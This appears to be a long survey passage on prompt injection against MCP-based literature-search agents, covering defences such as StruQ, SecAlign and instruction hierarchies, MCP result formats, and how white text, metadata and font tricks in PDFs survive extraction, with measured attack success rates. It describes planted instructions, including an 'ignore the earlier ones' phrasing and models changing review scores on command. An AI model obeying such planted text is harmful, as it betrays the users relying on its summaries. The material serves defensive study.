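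This advice applies to literature services. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes an MCP server as a web API with the same vulnerabilities as any other. A server that joins an agent's search terms into an SQL string is open to ordinary SQL injection, which a parameterised query prevents. But the server also passes on text that strangers deposited elsewhere, and whether that text is safe depends on what processes it next, which for a literature agent is a language model.

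### What a model does with a JSON record

A JSON record is part of the same token sequence as the rest of the conversation, so the model applies the same calculations to the field names, the quotation marks and the words of the abstract. Models are trained on a lot of JSON, so they usually treat the text after "abstract" as an abstract. But they learn this behavior from examples, whereas a JSON parser uses fixed rules to determine where a string ends.

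Encoding doesn't help either. It works in SQL and HTML because only certain characters can turn data into code, and software can find and replace all of them. English has no such characters, so a polite sentence with no unusual punctuation can be an instruction, and the same sentence might be a harmless quotation in a paper about AI security.

A strict grammar protects some fields. A field that accepts only a four-digit year can't hold an instruction, and MCP lets a server declare such types in an output schema. But an abstract has to be free text, which can contain any words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that a valid input can still contain hostile instructions. To stop them, a system would have to identify the instructions inside the data and then decide whether the model should follow them. A parser can't do either, because both depend on what the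 text means.

David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. A database handles instructions and data differently, so developers can enforce the difference, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Marking data, training models to give priority to the real instructions and detecting attacks are all attempts to add a distinction that language models don't have. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that developers who expect a complete fix will build systems that can't cope when the fix fails.

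David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program. If a language model will always be confusable, they have to limit the damage instead, mainly with ordinary software outside the model.

### Do models notice where text comes from?

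Chat systems tag each piece of text with a role, such as system, user or tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such tags useful but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". Two recent studies measured how much these tags affect a model's behavior.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in the tags for different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then applied it to messages from 200 real conversations and found that a message's style had a stronger effect than its tags on how the model internally represented its role. When they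 put users' messages inside tool tags, the classifier still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages 1,000 times, varying the words around it, and asked an agent to summarise each page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. Ye and colleagues think models resist familiar attacks mainly because they recognise them from training, not because they can identify which text came from a tool. If so, a good score on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it can't show whether leading closed models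 have the same weakness.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied behaviour instead, giving 14 open models conflicting instructions about harmless matters, such as how to format a name or where to save a file. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction reached the model. Among replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages.

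A message's role affected which instruction the models followed less than a developer would hope. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B followed the user's instruction over a conflicting one from a tool result only 53% of the time. When the tasks involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed a policy less often if it was in the real system message than if it was in a labelled user message. A keyword search found that at most 3% of the replies in two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged. These conflicts weren't attacks, so the models had no particular reason to be suspicious, but a database would never treat a name as a command because of its position in a message.

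### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Some researchers think models can learn the separation that databases enforce. Chen and colleagues designed StruQ as the equivalent of a parameterised query for language models. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately.

One part is ordinary software. It puts the instruction and the data into a fixed template, separated by tokens reserved for that purpose, and deletes anything in the data that would produce one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one token can create another. This firmly guarantees, as a database does, that an attacker can't forge the separators. It would stop the kind of forged marker that made Collu and colleagues' hidden instructions much more effective.

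The other part is training. Chen and colleagues started with a standard collection of instructions, data and good answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to the data section of each example that had one, sometimes after a fake answer to the first instruction. The correct answer always responded to the first instruction, so the model learned to ignore the one in the data.

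The StruQ paper tested its method on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using attacks that planted an instruction to print a particular word. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Llama, no defence | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction simply added to the data | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Instruction to ignore the earlier ones | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
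| Fake answer with forged separators | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake answer with near copies of the separators | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Instruction that another model wrote and revised for each case | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text found by automated search with full access to the model | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped almost all the handwritten attacks and had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. But it was much weaker against attacks optimised for a specific case, which look less like the training examples.

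Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, offered an explanation for this weakness. StruQ's training raises the probability of the right answer, but a model can produce an enormous number of different answers, so this does little to lower the probability of the attacker's preferred one. SecAlign trains on both. For each input containing a planted instruction, it uses a desirable answer $a$, which responds to the real instruction, and an undesirable answer $b$, which responds to the planted one. Let $g(a)$ be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of $a$, compared with the original model, and let $g(b)$ be the same for $b$. Training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

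$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(a) - g(b)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the original model to give the desirable answer and less likely to give the undesirable one.

Without a defence, the strongest attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on versions of Mistral and Llama 3 that already followed instructions well. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. None of the handwritten attacks worked against SecAlign.

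These results didn't last long. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) used a stronger search method that succeeded 75% of the time against the SecAlign version of Mistral and 57% against the SecAlign version of Llama 3. They assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and knew everything else in its input, which they admit is often unrealistic. Someone who hid an attack in a preprint wouldn't know what a doctor had asked an agent, or which other papers it had read. But anyone can download an open model's weights. The attack also showed that SecAlign had made hostile inputs harder to find without eliminating them.

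### Ranking the sources of instructions

StruQ and SecAlign divide the input into instructions and data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking instructions on more than two levels. They compared language models to an operating system in which every program has full control of the computer. Real operating systems give programs different privileges, so the team wanted models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that they trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between instructions from three levels.

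OpenAI's current order is system, developer, user and then tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define how it should work. Take the levels in order, starting with the most privileged. At each level, let $R$ be the responses that are still acceptable after the levels above it (at first, all possible responses), and let $S$ be the responses that satisfy this level's own instructions. The set of acceptable responses then becomes

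$$R_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} R \cap S & \text{if some response is in both sets,} \\ R & \text{if none is.} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, the model follows a lower-level instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-level one. Suppose the doctor asks for a balanced summary of the evidence on drug X. A planted instruction to leave out all the negative results conflicts with this request, so the model should ignore it. But a planted request to mention a particular trial doesn't conflict with any higher-level instruction, so on a literal reading of the rule, the model should comply. StruQ's rule is stricter, because under it the model should ignore every instruction in the data, including harmless ones like the phrases that ICML planted in papers.

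To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks that a short program could mark, such as keeping a password secret. A second model attacked the model in training and revised its attacks based on which ones had worked. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. Without these requests, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

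After the training, GPT-5 Mini resisted 100% of an internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model on the simple tasks and let them keep revising their attempts. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% before the training to 11.7% after it, and to 7.1% when a second copy of the model also checked the responses. The two tests used different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but people could still fool a model that had resisted every attack in a fixed set.

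### Why the boundary stays statistical

All three methods make the attacker's preferred response less likely on inputs similar to the training examples, but they can't rule it out on every input. A language model gives some probability to every possible next token, and training only adjusts these probabilities. Chrome for Developers cites the probabilistic nature of models as a reason nobody can guarantee safety inside one.

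Testing can't provide the guarantee either. Pandya and colleagues allowed their attacker 25 extra tokens from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, which makes about $10^{125}$ possible sequences. Even a very large test covers almost none of them. A parameterised query doesn't need this kind of testing, because the database parses the query before it fills in the values.

A low success rate also offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. After the training, about 0.4% of individual attempts against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 55% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 0.55$. Repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chances against a correctly parameterised SQL query.

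David C is therefore right that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Training that cuts the success rate of human attackers by two-thirds is still worthwhile, and David C also recommends making attacks harder. But the protection from training applies to any text, whether it arrives as JSON or as a web page. The JSON format itself protects only the boundaries between fields, and only for software that parses them.

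*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even if instructions and data were perfectly separated, false data could still corrupt the arguments an agent passes to its tools. For example, an agent could copy a false dose from the drug X preprint into a dosage calculator.

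## What does an MCP tool hand to the model?

JSON keeps the fields of a paper's record separate only for software that parses them. MCP's benefit to a literature agent therefore depends on what happens to the record between the database and the model. The MCP specification sets the message format, but the server's developer chooses most of the content, and the client's developer decides which parts reach the model.

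### One search, message by message

The current version of the Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to its *Overview* (2026), clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0. A request has an ID, a method name and parameters, and the response has the same ID and either a result or an error.

To search for papers on drug X, the client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server responds with each tool's name, a plain-English description, and an input schema listing its arguments and their types. The client passes these to the model, so the model reads text from the server's operator before it reads any paper.

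The model then picks a tool, and the client sends the call to the server. With the protocol version and a few other technical details left out, the message looks like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_papers",
    "arguments": {"query": "drug X trial", "max_results": 1}
  }
}
```

The server queries its database and responds. Suppose it finds the invented preprint whose author planted an instruction in the abstract:

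```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "(the record below, as one string)"}
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "id": "preprint-0417",
      "title": "Drug X in forty patients",
      "authors": ["A. Lee", "B. Moreau"],
      "year": 2026,
      "licence": "CC BY 4.0",
      "abstract": "We gave drug X to 40 patients ... (planted instruction) ...",
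      "link": "(address of the PDF)"
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The record appears twice because a tool result has two places for data, `content` and `structuredContent`. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page defines `content` as a list of items, which can be text, images, audio, links to files, or embedded files. The `structuredContent` field holds JSON that a program can use directly. A tool that fills `structuredContent` should also put the same JSON into `content` as text, so older clients can read it.

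Using MCP therefore doesn't guarantee that the model gets a structured record. A server could validly return a PDF's whole text as one text item, images of its pages, or only a link. Even `structuredContent`, which used to require an object with named fields, can be any JSON value under the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July 2026, including a single string containing an entire article.

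Text can also reach the model through error messages. When a tool fails, the server describes the problem in a text item, and the specification advises clients to show the description to the model so it can correct its call. If the message quotes the title of a paper the server couldn't process, the model reads words that the paper's author chose.

Many servers still use an older version of the protocol. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted a random sample of 1,000 servers from the official registry. On 24 November, they could identify the protocol version of 549, and 73% of those responded only to the older one. On such a server, the search would begin with an extra handshake, and the result might have no `resultType`. Of the 523 servers that completed the older handshake, 120 used versions from before June 2025, when the protocol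 added `structuredContent`, so their results might have only `content`.

### What an output schema guarantees

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes MCP tools as taking typed parameters but returning free-form results. This difference arises because the specification requires every tool to have an input schema but makes an output schema optional.

If a tool has an output schema, the server must return structured results that conform to it, and the client should check that they do. In specifications, "must" is a requirement and "should" is a strong recommendation, so a client that skips the check can still comply with the standard.

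Part of the output schema for the search tool might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "year": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1900},
    "licence": {"enum": ["CC BY 4.0", "CC0 1.0", "other"]},
    "abstract": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["year", "licence", "abstract"]
}
```

A client that checks results would reject one with an instruction in the year or licence field, but it would accept any string as an abstract, including one with a planted instruction. The developer could set a maximum length, but any limit that fits a normal abstract leaves room for an extra sentence. Titles and authors' names have the same problem on a smaller scale. The specification's example, a weather tool, also has a free-text field for describing the conditions.

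A schema like this one also allows fields it doesn't mention, unless the developer forbids them. A server could therefore add a "note" field containing any text, and the result would still be valid.

A more serious gap is that the schema applies only to `structuredContent`. In one of the specification's examples, `structuredContent` contains a list of users with their IDs, while `content` contains an English sentence about the same users. No rule requires the two to match. A client could check `structuredContent` and then give the model the unchecked text in `content`.

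### Sanitising without a method

The specification requires servers to check their inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool, and "sanitize tool outputs". It recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, show users a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

The rule about sanitising is only three words long and doesn't specify what a server should remove. A developer could reasonably consider a server's output sanitised if the server strips every script from an abstract but leaves the planted sentence in place.

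The message format also has no label for text written by a stranger. An item in `content` can carry notes on its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but not on whether to trust it. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, describe an attempt to add such a label in a company's file-transfer server, which wrapped outside content in unique markers showing its source. The attempt failed because the specification has no provision for such markers.

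Krakauer and Schaad also rate output sanitising as a low-confidence control. A developer can test it against known attacks, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the attack, without exploiting any bug. Their evidence is limited to one case study in which they took part, and they didn't measure how often attacks succeeded. They used the June 2025 specification, but the July 2026 version still has no trust label for results.

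They trace the problem to the protocol, because it sends data and instructions through the same channel. A label in the protocol wouldn't be enough on its own, since Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a model might ignore it. The label would be more useful to the client, which could, for example, block the agent from sending emails after it reads untrusted text.

MCP has labels for whole tools, called annotations. One, `openWorldHint`, indicates whether a tool deals with outside parties, as a literature search does. In a March 2026 blog post, MCP's maintainers suggest that clients could examine the output of such tools more closely (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They also say that annotations don't make a model resist prompt injection and that a dishonest server can provide false ones. Five proposals for new annotations were open at the time, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for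 trust and sensitivity labels.

Many developers don't use the existing annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers, and 195 worked. None of the 2,766 tools on those 195 servers had a serious error in its schema, but 58.8% had no annotations at all. A client is supposed to assume the worst about a tool without annotations, but the maintainers admit that clients vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

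### Which version the model sees

The specification doesn't settle whether the model should see `content`, `structuredContent` or both. *What MCP clients actually do with tool results*, a 2026 survey, reports what 18 open-source projects show the model, based on each project's source code. It has 19 entries because Microsoft's agent framework behaves differently in its two programming languages.

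| What the model receives when a result has both | Clients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only `content` | 10 | Gemini CLI, Cline, LibreChat, Zed |
| Only `structuredContent` | 4 | Codex, VS Code |
| Both | 4 | Google's Python agent kit, opencode |
| Both, with `structuredContent` alone if `content` is empty | 1 | hermes-agent |

In just over half of these clients, the part of the result that the schema covers never reaches the model in ordinary conversation. Some clients handle that part differently when the model writes code. Goose, for example, gives the model only `content` in conversation, but its code sandbox uses `structuredContent` when it is available. Types are more useful in code because a program can read the year without reading the abstract.

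The survey leaves out closed-source clients, but *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped* reports a test of four of them by a user of the code editor Cursor in August 2026. A test server put different random markers in `content` and `structuredContent`, and the user asked the model to repeat every marker it could see. In Cursor, the model repeated only the marker from `content`. In Claude Code, the Claude desktop app and the ChatGPT desktop app, `structuredContent` took priority.

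When the test server left `content` empty, Cursor's model received nothing, even though the chat window showed the user the full structured result. Cursor's staff confirmed this was a fault. A person checking a result on screen may therefore see something the model never received, or miss something it did receive. *MCP server*, a bug report about GitLab's command-line tool, describes a server that put its real output in `content` and only page counts in `structuredContent`. Because Claude Code uses `structuredContent` over `content`, its users saw the page counts and not the data.

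A security filter that reads only `structuredContent` would miss an instruction in `content`, which is the version most of the surveyed clients pass to the model. Developers proposed clarifying the rules, but MCP's core maintainers deferred the proposal in May 2026.

### What servers send

A client can pass on typed data only if the server sends it. *What MCP servers actually put on the wire*, the companion survey, examined the source code of 22 popular open-source servers and found that only three send `structuredContent`. Another eight send JSON as a string inside a text item, and ten send other text, such as prose or a formatted page. The last one, Supabase's database server, has output schemas in its code, but a wrapper removes them and sends only text.

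The survey's author picked the servers partly to show different approaches, so 19 out of 22 isn't an estimate for MCP as a whole. Twenty-two servers are also far too few to represent all MCP servers. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found 98,542 remote servers offering about 1.18 million tools in a November census.

Still, the two surveys are consistent. Since many clients show the model only `content`, developers have to put everything the model needs there, which leaves little reason to fill in `structuredContent` too. The three servers that do send `structuredContent` use it mainly for display, such as file previews.

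Losing the typed version matters less for the model than for the ordinary software between the server and the model. The model reads text either way, because a client that prefers `structuredContent` converts it to a string before passing it on. If the text item contains JSON, a client can parse it and recover the fields, but it has no schema to check them against. If the server has turned the record into prose, the boundaries between the fields may be lost.

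The server for Tavily, a web search service, for example, takes the detailed JSON that Tavily's interface returns and flattens it into text with the headings "Title", "URL" and "Content". Suppose a literature server did the same with the drug X preprint. The author could end the abstract with a line that looks like another heading, such as one for peer review, or like the start of a second search result. Correct software would keep that line inside the abstract if the result stayed in JSON, but once it is flattened, neither a program nor the model can reliably tell the author's headings from the server's. Flattening gives up the one protection that JSON does provide, and is the same mistake as building an SQL query by joining strings.

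### What literature tools return

Most scholarly MCP servers provide search and metadata, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026). There are servers for arXiv, PubMed, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and one that combines arXiv, OpenAlex, PubMed Central, bioRxiv and medRxiv.

PubMed alone has several MCP tools, and they return quite different things. *pubmed-mcp-server* searches both PubMed and Europe PMC, including preprints that PubMed doesn't have. *MCP Simple PubMed* is a smaller PubMed server, and Glama's *pubmed_articles* page shows the code of a third. *Pubmed Tools* describes the PubMed tool in ToolUniverse, a collection from Harvard's Zitnik Lab.

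| Tool | What the record contains | How full text arrives |
|---|---|---|
| *pubmed-mcp-server* | Abstract, authors, journal, subject headings, grants | As text, divided into sections, with references |
| *MCP Simple PubMed* | Abstract and metadata | As a download, for open-access articles |
| Glama's *pubmed_articles* | Search results in a text item | Through a separate option for fetching the PDF |
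| Zitnik Lab's article tool | Title, full abstract, authors and affiliations, journal, dates, DOI, subject headings, grants, references | Not included |

All of them give the agent abstracts or search results, which can contain an author's own words. The subject headings are safer, because PubMed takes them from a fixed vocabulary. It is also hard to tell from a server's name where its text comes from. A doctor might choose *pubmed-mcp-server* expecting PubMed's selection of journals, but its other search tool would bring in preprints from Europe PMC.

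OpenAlex, a large open index of research, shows how little a format can do on its own. It stores an abstract as an inverted index, which lists each word with its positions in the text. "We gave drug X to patients who needed drug X" would become something like this:

```
{"We": [0], "gave": [1], "drug": [2, 8], "X": [3, 9], "to": [4],
 "patients": [5], "who": [6], "needed": [7]}
```

This doesn't read as a sentence, and a planted instruction would be just as scrambled. But an agent needs a readable abstract, so software puts the words back in order, which would also restore a planted instruction word for word. *Distribird* (2026), a system that searches the literature to help set up statistical models, reorders abstracts this way. It also uses Semantic Scholar, which supplies abstracts and links to open-access PDFs, so an agent that follows one of those links is reading a PDF again.

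DeepXiv-SDK offers more detailed records than the other services. It lets an agent choose how much to read: brief metadata, an overview with a list of sections, the first 10,000 characters, a single section, or the whole paper as marked-up text or JSON. However, Qian and colleagues state in their section on licensing that the service returns a link when an agent needs the original paper, because most arXiv licences don't let other services redistribute the full text.

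Their sample record has more than a dozen fields, and most of them could hold a sentence. The exceptions include the publication date, the number of citations, and the token counts that help an agent decide what it has room to read. The title, abstract and section headings come from the paper's author. A small language model reads the first 2,048 tokens of each paper and summarises it. The same model picks up to five keywords and matches authors to institutions. An instruction near the start of a paper would therefore reach this model before the agent's model, and could influence fields that don't look like the author's work.

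MCP-DBLP, a server that looks up computer science references, writes the finished citations directly to a file and gives the model only the file's location. Its developers wanted to stop models from garbling citations, but the design would also keep an instruction planted in a title from reaching the model during export. This approach can't work for a summary of the evidence on drug X, because the model has to read the evidence to summarise it.

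Canedo (2026), in *paper.json*, proposes that authors write the structured record themselves. Each PDF would come with a JSON file that has required fields for the title, authors, abstract, claims, things the paper does not claim, and instructions for reproducing the results. Each claim has a statement in ordinary English and a short ID that lets an agent cite it precisely. In a pilot with five papers and one model, an agent reading only the prose of one paper made up a command, while an agent with the JSON file found the real one.

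The format gives a dishonest author more opportunities than an abstract does. The reproduction field holds commands for an agent to run on the command line, and the author can mark them as needing no human involvement. Canedo's validation software checks that the required fields are present and that the IDs match those in the paper, but it can't check whether a claim is true or what a command does. Canedo warns that an inaccurate file is worse than none, because agents will trust it.

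Canedo's own paper also opens with a note inviting language models to test its claims and post their findings on GitHub. The note is in plain view and well-meant, but an agent that followed it would be doing something its user may never have requested. A filter that removed every instruction to AI agents would remove this note too.

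## Which hidden instructions does a JSON record remove?

Writing JSON is the last step in making a record of a paper, and it removes no planted instructions because a JSON string can hold any text. Any removal happens earlier, when the author types the paper's details into a form or a program extracts the text from a file.

Converting a paper can affect a hidden instruction in three ways. Selection means copying only certain parts of the paper. If a record has no field for a PDF's file properties, an instruction in those properties can't reach the model. Rendering means drawing each page as an image and reading it with optical character recognition (OCR), which leaves out text that isn't visible on the page. Flattening means extracting the words without their colour, size or position, so hidden text stays in the record but nothing shows that it was hidden.

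Selection and rendering can remove planted content, while flattening keeps it and makes it harder to spot. The invented preprint about drug X contains four planted items: a line of white text, an instruction in the PDF's keywords, a sentence in the abstract, and a table with a false result. How the service made its record determines which of these reach the agent.

### Details the author types in

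An author who deposits a preprint usually fills in a form with the title, the authors' names and the abstract. A service can build a record from that form without opening the PDF. Qian and colleagues build part of DeepXiv-SDK's record this way, collecting arXiv's own metadata through OAI-PMH, a standard that repositories use to share their catalogues.

This kind of record is built from the form, so it leaves out the white text and the PDF's keywords, which are only in the file. The protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and it works for every method of hiding text in a PDF, including future ones.

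But the author also controls the form. The planted sentence goes into it with the rest of the abstract, and an author who knows that services use the form could add the other instructions too, for instance in a keywords or comments box. The false table stays in the PDF, but authors normally put their main result in the abstract. The agent may therefore read that drug X works without seeing the table, which might have given reason to doubt the claim.

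A record this short also lacks the methods and results an agent needs to summarise the evidence on drug X properly for the doctor, so the service has to get the full text from somewhere.

### Publisher XML

PubMed Central stores full articles in JATS, an XML format with tags for the parts of a journal article. The US National Library of Medicine's *Introduction to Publishing Tag Set* describes one version of JATS as a format that articles can be converted into to make them more uniform.

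JATS mostly records the role of a piece of text, such as title or paragraph, rather than its appearance. PubMed Central's *General Tagging Practice* tells publishers to use bold and italic tags only to make particular words stand out, and to leave the tag out when a whole title is bold. A sentence in white text would probably become an ordinary paragraph if it got into the XML.

Whether a hidden instruction gets into a JSON record depends on which file the record is converted from. A journal that typesets an article from its own edited text has no reason to copy a line of white text from the author's PDF. Researchers often treat the journal's XML as the clean version of a paper. For example, *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta, 2026) used publishers' JATS XML files as the correct text when scoring PDF-reading software on 4,521 articles.

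But not all JATS comes from a publisher. PubMed Central also accepts manuscripts from authors, in various file formats. Outside companies convert these to JATS, according to NCBI, the US government centre that runs the archive. Word files can hide text, as PDFs can. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a Word document with a false security certification in hidden text. Two common extraction tools, markitdown and python-docx, output the false claim as an ordinary part of the document. The conversion companies may use better tools, or their staff may notice a strange sentence, but nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

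Some JATS files start out as PDFs. According to LaLIST, a French site about scientific information, a project began in July 2020 to add COVID-19 preprints to Europe PMC. The project collected PDFs from servers including arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv and converted them to JATS. An agent that receives such a record can't assume that it came from a publisher's edited text.

The PDF's keywords are probably lost on this route, because journals usually ask authors for keywords separately. According to the documentation for GROBID, a free program that turns papers into structured text, the XML in PubMed Central sometimes has keywords that aren't in the PDF. As with the deposit form, a dishonest author could put an instruction in the journal's keywords box instead. The planted sentence in the abstract and the false table are both part of the article, so a faithful conversion keeps them.

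### Text extracted from the PDF

Most documents in large collections of scientific papers are available only as PDFs, according to GROBID's documentation. Foppiano and colleagues call GROBID the standard tool for structuring these PDFs, and several of the largest open collections of papers rely on it.

GROBID first uses its pdfalto component to read the PDF's drawing commands and list each word with its font, size and position. A machine-learning model then divides the pages into areas such as the header, body and bibliography. A second model identifies the title, authors and abstract in the header, and a third labels the words in the body as paragraphs, section titles, tables and so on. GROBID outputs an XML file that a developer can easily convert to JSON.

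White text gets through because pdfalto reads the drawing commands, not the finished page. A user reported on GROBID's GitHub page that its output contained a lot of duplicated text, which turned out to be in the PDFs in white on a white background. In one article, the white text included a page header with the words "FOR PEER REVIEW", so the user suspected that the publisher had coloured an earlier version of the text white instead of deleting it. This was an accident in a few published articles, not a controlled test, but GROBID would presumably treat a planted sentence the same way. The case also shows that white text in a paper isn't always an attack.

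Which field the white text ends up in depends on its position on the page. GROBID's models use position and font as clues, so they might label a white line just below the abstract as part of the abstract, and a white line between two paragraphs as a third paragraph. The final record would contain the words but not their colour. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, warn that when a filter receives only the extracted text, the evidence that makes the text suspicious may already be lost.

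Other extraction tools have the same weakness. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested 16 PDF tools, not including GROBID, on 25 one-page PDFs. Each PDF had a different mismatch between the visible page and the text that software might extract. Eleven contained hidden text, and the popular Python libraries PyPDF and PDFMiner extracted it from all eleven. LlamaParse and OpenDataLoader, two company-built tools designed for use with language models, did better but still output the wrong text for 10 and 11 of the 25 PDFs, respectively.

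One of the 25 used an altered font table. All six tools that only extract text returned the stored word instead of the visible one. A filter for hidden text can't fix this, since the PDF contains no hidden text.

Word and HTML files add more ways to hide text. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tried 19 hiding techniques in Word, HTML and PDF files on five programs that load documents into AI search systems. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 combinations.

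### Plants that chatbots lose

Some hidden text disappears during extraction. Ma and colleagues developed a way for conferences to hide instructions in submissions and compared it with four older methods on 120 papers. They uploaded the papers to commercial chatbots and asked for reviews. The table shows how often the review contained a marker specified in the hidden instruction. Where they tested two versions of a chatbot, the table gives results for the newer one.

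| Where the instruction was | Qwen | ChatGPT | Grok | Kimi | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File metadata | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Off the page | 0% | 62% | 57% | 3% | 0% |
| Transparent text at the end of the last page | 51% | 12% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny transparent text on the first page | 69% | 77% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible text underneath normal lines | 100% | 42% | 78% | 92% | 82% |

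The instruction in the metadata never worked, probably because of selection: the chatbots extract only the text of the pages. This suggests that the keywords in the drug X preprint would have no effect if the doctor uploaded the PDF to one of these chatbots. But a developer of a literature service could copy the keywords into the record, instruction included. According to GROBID's documentation, pdfalto also extracts a PDF's metadata and annotations for later use.

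Ma and colleagues conclude that Kimi and Doubao delete transparent text, and that Qwen ignores text outside the page. They saw only the chatbots' answers, not the extracted text, so the models could have received the instructions and not followed them. But Kimi followed an instruction placed underneath normal lines 92% of the time, so it is unlikely that its model was simply good at resisting. By contrast, Ma and colleagues attribute the drop in some of ChatGPT's results between versions to the newer model recognising some of the instructions as malicious and refusing to follow them.

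The chatbots' cleaning therefore seems to target particular hiding methods rather than hidden text in general. Liu and Ming also found that Kimi's cleaning mostly removed hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line. A few characters are too short for an instruction, but they can change a code or a number.

### Reading the page as an image

Rendering avoids the need to counter each hiding method separately. Keuper tested it in September 2025 as part of the study of manipulated reviews. Keuper placed an instruction above the title of a paper in a conference's standard template and made three versions, with the instruction in normal black text, white text or tiny type. Keuper checked the output of ordinary extraction tools for the instruction. For the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, Keuper uploaded the PDF and asked a question about its content that would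 show whether the chatbot had received the instruction.

Every tool read the black text. ChatGPT and PyMuPDF, a common Python library, also read the white and tiny text, but Gemini read neither. Mistral OCR, a commercial document reader, output all three versions of the instruction when Keuper gave it the PDF, but only the black text when given an image of the page. Whether it removes a hidden instruction can therefore depend on whether a developer sends it a PDF or an image.

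This was a small test that recorded only a yes or no for each tool, and Keuper didn't use hidden text in the larger experiment that followed. Keuper used Mistral OCR to convert 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024, added an instruction before the converted text, and had ten models review the papers. The larger experiment therefore shows what happens once an instruction has survived conversion.

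The best evidence comes from an instruction to give low scores, because acceptance rates were often high already. It reduced the acceptance rate to 0% for five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 94% of the papers without an instruction. GPT-5 Mini's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100% with the favourable instruction and fell to 0% with the unfavourable one. Three open models barely reacted to either, but more than half of their reviews gave ratings outside the conference's scale. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may also be easier to manipulate.

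Rendering protects a reader only if the software always uses it. Liu and Ming tested 25 PDFs on the Gemini website in 2026, and none fooled it, even when harmless pages were added to bring each PDF up to 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 fooled it, apparently because Gemini had switched to extracting the text without telling the user. Few articles are that long, but a thesis or a clinical trial report can be. Twelve of the 25 PDFs succeeded even at one page when sent through Google's programming interface, which developers use to build their own agents.

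The name of a tool is also a poor guide to whether it analyses page images or extracts text. Foppiano and colleagues class Docling, an open-source converter, as a vision-based system because it analyses page images. But Liu and Ming ran it in a mode that extracts text, and it output the wrong text for 18 of their 25 PDFs.

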